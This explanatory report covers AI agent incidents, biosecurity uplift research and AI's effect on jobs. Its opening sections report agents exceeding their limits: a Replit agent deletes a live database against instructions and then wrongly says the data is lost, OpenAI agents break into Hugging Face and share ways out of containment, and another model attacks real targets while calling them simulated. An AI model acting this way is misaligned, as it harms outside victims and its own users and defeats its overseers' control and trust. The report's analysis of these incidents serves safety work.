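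Harm of this kind can also happen in everyday use, without any hacking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

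The Replit agent already had access to the database, so it disobeyed an instruction but did not breach a security barrier. It harmed its own user, who noticed quickly and could undo the damage. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents, had no say in their permissions and had to investigate the intrusion from outside. Isolated test systems would have helped in both cases, but a user who gives an agent access to valuable data can at least back it up first.

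### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes other unauthorised access, including to databases of widely used code and to foreign government databases holding health information. In September, OpenAI had publicly disclosed six more cases of concerning behaviour, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

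The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full set of incidents, so the public cannot tell how many involved an outside victim. Some may have been near misses that ended inside OpenAI's systems. There is also no public figure for the number of test runs, so outsiders cannot calculate how often control fails.

It is also unclear how criminal law applies to such break-ins. A person who hacks another company commits a felony, but according to Fortune (2026), the law does not settle whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out that the offence depends on knowingly hacking a site.

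California instead uses two civil claims, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning here that it interferes with a community's safe use of its property, including computers.

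California wants a court order against these practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it might count differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company much more.

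OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that last point, but they do not disprove the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings. OpenAI concedes in its own account that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

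### How often agents cross limits in tests

Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of these incidents. In some of them, a model can finish its task only by going outside the stated scope, or by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to do so. In a hacking exercise modelled on its own incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop is large, but Anthropic says uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to judge how worrying the lower rate is. The exercises also give models unusual opportunities to misbehave, so the percentages are not direct estimates of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

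The two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the setting was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, where the models might be more careful. But Mythos 5 also described its setting as simulated while it was attacking real companies, so such statements offer little reassurance.

Customers have some protection that the test runs lacked. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it first reported, and that the filters on autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

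Tests on single agents can also miss behaviour that spreads between agents. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common as the run went on. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training agents to work in teams. Complex attempts to cheat also increased during the run, and the training then reinforced them.

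When agents can communicate, what one discovers becomes available to all. OpenAI's agents used the message board to share ways of reaching the internet, so an agent that would never have found one alone could read about it there. Testing a single agent in isolation could therefore badly underestimate what a large group will do.

### Faulty tests or misaligned agents

Some observers mainly blame the test set-ups. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and repeated that view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* after Anthropic's disclosure. California similarly dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack foreseeable. Good evidence supports this reading. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic believes proper isolation from the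 internet would have prevented its incidents.

Others think this explanation excuses the models too readily. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the Hugging Face attack. A weak barrier explains how agents could reach outside systems, but not why some did so while others in the same tests refused. Before attacking Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents had noted that doing so was probably unauthorised.

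A separate incident suggests that accidental internet access was not the whole problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own cybersecurity testing, after the testers had deliberately given it access. This rules out a broken barrier as a cause, though unclear instructions could still have contributed.

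The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far supports both. Poor containment gave the agents access, and misaligned behaviour led some of them to use it. Fixing either problem might have prevented the harm. The explanations lead to different expectations about ordinary use, because better test sandboxes will not protect a customer who gives a misaligned agent access to real systems.

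More experiments could show how much each cause contributes:

- **Change the evidence.** An agent that is honestly mistaken should stop once it has good evidence that the target is real. Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so the evidence to change in its case was about permission, and there it did respond.
- **Change the model.** If the set-up were the whole explanation, different models should behave alike in it. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models in Anthropic's hacking exercise suggests that the model matters too.
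- **Make the rules clear.** Testers could name the permitted targets and let the agent report that a task is impossible. Confusion would be a poor excuse for an agent that still attacked somebody else.
- **Count ordinary use.** Developers could publish the number of unauthorised actions alongside the number of tasks in which an agent had the opportunity to take one. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 look reassuring, but that total includes runs that may never have had internet access.

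Outside investigators can check whether developers interpret such evidence fairly. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from before and after the incidents.

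## Biosecurity: how much AI helps an attacker

A biological attack, like most cyberattacks, starts with a person who wants to cause harm. There appears to be no public record of anyone causing an epidemic with AI's help, so the evidence comes from tests of models, experiments with volunteers and expert forecasts. Most of it concerns uplift, which is what AI adds to the tools people already have.

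### From intent to outbreak

Public policy reports describe a biological attack in broad stages: intent, knowledge, materials, laboratory work, release, and the response by doctors and health agencies, which affects how far the disease spreads.

A simple model shows how much AI's help at one step can matter. Let N be the number of people who try in a year. Let k, m, s and r be the shares of those reaching each step who gain the knowledge, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and complete a release. The expected number of releases in a year, A, is then:

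A = N × k × m × s × r

If AI doubles k and changes nothing else, A doubles, but it may still be tiny if s is close to zero. If AI also doubles s by helping people work out why an experiment failed, A quadruples. N could grow too, if people who had thought an attack was beyond them decide to try. A test of a model's knowledge mainly provides evidence about k.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

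General chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, so a beginner can use one to understand a field or plan a project. This could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Biological design tools are specialised AI systems that work with biological data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. Scientists use them to propose new molecules, for example for drugs, but the tools could also extend what an expert is able to make in an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for chatbots and design tools.

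The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that somebody still has to make and test an organism designed on a computer, and that the design may turn out to be useless. The same briefing reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is concerned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss.

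AI agents may weaken the distinction between chatbots and biological design tools, because an agent built on a chatbot could run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents can manage the first interactions with such tools. This falls far short of producing a dangerous design, and the researchers recommend further tests of what agents can design. The experiments with volunteers described below all studied chatbots, so they provide little evidence about design tools.

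### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full version has 279 questions, 172 of which include images.

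Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

The experts averaged about 22%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities. The result is impressive, but o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. If a project depended on three such answers and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 9% of the time (0.44³ ≈ 0.085).

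Zhang and colleagues had novices work on computer-based biology problems, some for up to 13 hours, with either several AI models or the internet alone. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

However, novices with AI still failed most of the time. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that their accuracy was 5% without AI and 17% with it. The sample was also small, with 10 people answering the written and multiple-choice questions and 47 doing the programming tasks.

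### The wet-lab trial

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of AI assistance in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other physical samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other group could use the internet, but with AI blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

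Together, the tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

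| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks: median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| All three core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main result, which is well within chance. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had little power to detect a benefit, and the result therefore doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

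Other measures favoured AI. At 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the stage was larger in the AI group, which also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

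The trial did not include obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Even the few who finished all three tasks had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

### Why high scores can go with small uplift

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the knowledge tests to a driver's manual, which someone can memorise without being able to drive. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, and both are hard to convey in text.

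Novices may also use a model less effectively than experts. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using models. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have solved the problem.

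A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 29 of them turned out to have a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 plans are counted as sound.

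This matters for newer models, because software updates can correct bad advice but cannot improve the user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the number completing it would have risen from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

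No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the 2025 trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They had seen the poor 2025 result, but not the later reanalysis that attributed part of it to errors newer models avoid.

Recent tests of models without human users have had mixed results. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), five AI agents read real laboratory records and chose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent attempted them once. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle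 everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026, but it too tests how agents work with data and doesn't measure what people can do with their help.

Repeating the human trial would be affordable, but the time it takes is a harder problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR (2026). The trial took a team of four more than a year, and the models it tested were already old when the results came out in February 2026.

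### Whether laboratory skill is still the limit

Many sceptics emphasise tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), from the history of weapons programmes, that money, materials and written instructions were not enough, even for governments. The wet-lab trial seems to support this view, because about 95% of the AI group failed to finish the core tasks even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory.

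Others consider the danger urgent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, warned in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) that advancing AI was likely to lower the barriers to causing harm with biology. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of companies that make DNA in signing an open letter that called for mandatory screening of DNA orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the signatories). The DNA suppliers' signatures are stronger evidence of concern than the AI companies', because suppliers would have to do most of the screening work.

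SecureBio replies most directly to the sceptics in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. In their view, expert judgement is a real barrier, but an attacker may never face it because the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

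The trial offers some support for the first part of this argument, because more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. The argument depends more on the claim about the simplest route, which is much harder for outsiders to check because the details that could prove it would be dangerous to publish.

A sceptic can answer that an attacker must combine the basic skills. People may be able to learn each one in a few weeks, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Someone worried about the danger can reply that a determined attacker is not limited to eight weeks of half-day sessions, and that the participants' AI models were often wrong. The 2025 data cannot settle the matter. A longer trial with current models would test both replies, especially if the researchers recorded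 whether each failure came from a bad plan or bad technique.

### Forecasts of a large epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

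| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk | Equivalent average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | Once in about 330 years |
| AI gains several specified capabilities | 1.5% | Once in about 67 years |
| Same capabilities, with mandatory DNA screening and stronger model safeguards | 0.4% | Once in 250 years |

One of the specified capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That condition was plausible even in 2025, given o3's results against individual virologists. Judging by the last row, the experts thought two familiar measures could remove most of the added risk.

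These numbers are careful opinions, not measurements, and the experts gave them before anyone knew the result of the wet-lab trial. That result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group. If the experts in the 2025 study overestimated AI's practical help in the same way, their 1.5% is too high for the models of that time.

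Parry and colleagues later asked their own forecasters how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question counted accidental releases as well as attacks. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters had seen the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Estimates in the first survey varied widely, with a quarter of forecasters putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

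*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers. In its main scenario, AI helps people plan attacks and adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a complex virus. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In most years nobody would die, which makes this harm difficult to compare with losses that occur every year.

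The 10-point increase is an assumption, and the wet-lab trial found no such increase on its main measure. But the trial was too small to rule one out for better models, and the calculation shows that even a modest increase could be serious because the possible death toll is so large.

### Safeguards on AI models

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can filter out harmful answers. These safeguards act before an attacker has bought anything. Several companies' frameworks set capability thresholds for biology as well as for cyber.

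Determined users may get past safeguards. Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in obtaining information that could be used for harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not accuse them of intending harm. Legitimate researchers and attackers may ask similar questions, so a stricter filter also obstructs useful work. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards, so that it can fix the weakness before attackers use it.

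### Screening of DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies or make it on benchtop machines. Screening compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. It can stop an attacker whether or not they used AI, including when a model's safeguards have failed.

Until recently, screening in the United States was largely voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

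- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must send all but the shortest orders through a screening system that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
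- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy is enforced through federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy without Congress. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the whole US market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law early in 2027.

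Biosecurity experts broadly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. NIST must write the standards, verify the screening systems and test whether they catch dangerous orders.

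DNA suppliers operate internationally, so a gap in one country can weaken protection elsewhere. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the US market. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered every American buyer.

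The funder Sentinel Bio has proposed judging progress by two targets for 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The second target is important because a supplier can formally comply while its software misses dangerous sequences. Tests with AI-designed sequences would also show whether screening is keeping up with the design tools.

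### Public health capacity

If safeguards and screening both fail, the damage depends on how quickly health agencies detect an outbreak and how well they respond. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose continuous biological monitoring, better ways to trace an outbreak to its source, and stronger preparation for response and recovery. They also treat tracing as a deterrent, since an attacker who expects to be identified may decide not to act.

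Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. Unlike screening, these would also help in a natural pandemic, so the spending could be useful even if nobody attempts an attack. However, they take effect late in an attack. A new vaccine takes time to develop and distribute, so the first people infected would fall ill before it could protect them.

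## Labour: from automated tasks to lost jobs and wages

People can lose work to AI without anyone misusing it, whereas a biological attack requires someone who wants to cause harm. The data on labour are also much better, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. Some groups of workers are doing worse, but economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

### From a task to a job

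AI can take over or speed up a task, such as answering a customer or drafting a contract, without eliminating anyone's job. The employer then has to reorganise the work, and it can use the time saved to produce more, improve quality or manage with fewer people. If it wants fewer people, it is often easiest to leave vacancies unfilled, since layoffs are costly and unpopular. People who would have filled those vacancies have to look elsewhere, as do any workers the firm lays off, and some of them end up in worse-paid jobs.

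AI can also reduce the bargaining power of workers who keep their jobs. If software can do much of someone's work, their employer has less reason to worry about them resigning, so their pay may grow more slowly even if the firm dismisses nobody. But if AI handles the routine part of a job and the rest needs scarce judgement, the worker can become more valuable and ask for higher pay.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

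Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually estimate it by rating the tasks in a standard description of each occupation. These estimates don't measure whether employers adopt AI, whether they use it to replace or assist staff, or how customers respond when prices fall.

The last of these can decide whether jobs grow or shrink. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators who each translate 10 documents a week, and AI raises that to 12.5. Wages stay the same and are the agency's only cost, and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, so its price falls by 20% (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). The number of translators it then needs is:

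L = 100 × 1.25^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price.

| Elasticity (ε) | Documents ordered per week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak response) | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 2 (strong response) | 1,563 | 125 |

The same productivity gain destroys 11 jobs in the first row and creates 25 in the last. Demand for translation may well be responsive. Fortune (2026) described research finding that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. But those exports were goods, and selling more of them didn't necessarily create work for translators. If AI can do the whole job alone, agencies can fill extra orders without hiring anyone. A single agency can also grow by taking customers from its rivals while employment in the industry falls.

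New tasks can replace some of the old ones, such as checking AI output or fitting the tools into a firm's procedures. Results differ even among highly exposed occupations. South Korea's parliamentary budget office found that hiring of young people had fallen in routine clerical jobs but risen in highly skilled professions, according to Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026).

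### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), updated in August. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

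The sample showed no widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

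The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs; it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, so this sample contains little sign yet of weaker bargaining power.

The researchers also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, which distinguish handing a task to the AI from asking for help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over tasks, but did not show the same decline where they mostly asked for help. One possible reason is that new graduates have mainly textbook knowledge, which AI can replace more easily than knowledge gained from years of practice.

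Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken that explanation. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Education may matter even more. Before adjustment, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8.0 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

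That adjustment is hard to interpret because graduates may be having a bad few years for unrelated reasons, or AI may be hurting them because it does the kind of work they trained for. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. Interest rates alone would not explain that concentration.

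### Small effects in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who actually used AI, which the American researchers lacked. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, journalism and software development, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

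The study used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in outcomes for people who adopted chatbots with changes for similar people who did not. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. That was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

Work did change in other ways. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Adopters were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who switch may be unusually ambitious, though, so AI may not explain all of the faster growth.

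The Danish study also challenges the usual interpretation of the American one. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, employment should have fallen more in those workplaces.

This could still be consistent with a role for AI. A firm that has not adopted AI may postpone hiring because it expects to need fewer juniors, or it may lose business to a competitor that has adopted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention anticipation and wider market effects as weaknesses of studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. An effect that hits both groups equally would not appear in the Danish estimates.

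A bigger limitation is that the Danish records end in December 2024, when workplace AI mostly meant chatbots. The American gap has widened since then. Humlum and Vestergaard provide strong evidence against a large early effect on people who use AI, but weaker evidence about 2026, when agents can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Repeating the survey with 2026 records could show whether employment now falls at workplaces that adopt AI.

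### The Bank of Korea's figures

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, published an analysis of pension records and a household survey in August 2026. People aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 268,000 of the lost jobs (94%) were in industries highly exposed to AI (IANS, 2026). The number of jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 230,000, including 173,000 in the same exposed industries.

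Young people's employment fell most in information services (31.4%) and publishing (27.4%), followed by computer programming (16.6%) and professional services (11.6%). As in the American data, how firms used AI mattered. Losses were severe in industries that used it to automate work and limited in those that used it to assist staff, according to Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026).

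The 94% figure looks like strong evidence against AI, but the bank warns against reading it that way. Oh Sam-il, who leads its employment research team, said it was hard to call AI the main cause, and described it as something that speeds up or amplifies existing changes in hiring and work. 홍 (2026), in *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*, lists the other causes the bank considered:

- Digital industries hired too many people during the pandemic and have since been returning to normal.
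- Employers increasingly prefer experienced recruits whom they do not have to train.
- Remote work gives juniors fewer chances to learn from senior colleagues, which makes people who already have experience relatively more productive.

South Korea's young population is also shrinking, which would reduce the count even without AI. But this cannot easily explain why the losses were so concentrated in industries exposed to AI. Overhiring during the pandemic can explain that concentration, because digital businesses are highly exposed to AI and were among those that expanded most in that period.

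The Bank of Korea found that young people were entering exposed industries less often and, unlike in the American study, also leaving them more often. Some of those who left became unemployed. A shortage of openings therefore does not fully describe the Korean case.

The bank's follow-up in October looked at the quality of jobs. Young people used to wait for a good permanent post, which raised unemployment, but now more of them accept temporary, daily or part-time work. *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들* (홍, 2026) reports that the number entering the better jobs has shrunk by about 15–20%, and that the pay gap between regular and non-regular workers has widened since the pandemic. AI is again only part of the explanation, as the industries leading Korea's growth, such as semiconductors, also create relatively few regular jobs.

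### The job market in late 2026

In November 2026 US unemployment was 4.0%, low by historical standards. It had fallen by a tenth of a point, mainly because about 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). These totals do not identify AI as the cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring, which the unemployment rate can miss when people stop looking for work.

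The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cautions that the two figures are not comparable, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net gain of 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure is a count of announcements, while the construction figure is a statistical estimate. A laid-off graphic designer in New York is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

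Averaged over 42 months, the attributed layoffs come to about 5,000 a month. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing net employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice as many. A higher estimate is expected because the model can also capture hiring that never happened.

Call centres are a clearer case of an occupation in decline. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but does not prove that they caused the decline. The losses matter especially in poorer countries, where call centres had long offered a dependable route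 into formal office jobs.

Goldman has also followed Americans who lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Workers aged 35 and over had longer delays than younger ones. Young people seem to have more trouble getting a first job in an exposed occupation, while older people have more trouble recovering after losing one, which complicates the idea that AI mainly hurts the young. Goldman selected these workers by occupation, so some of them lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

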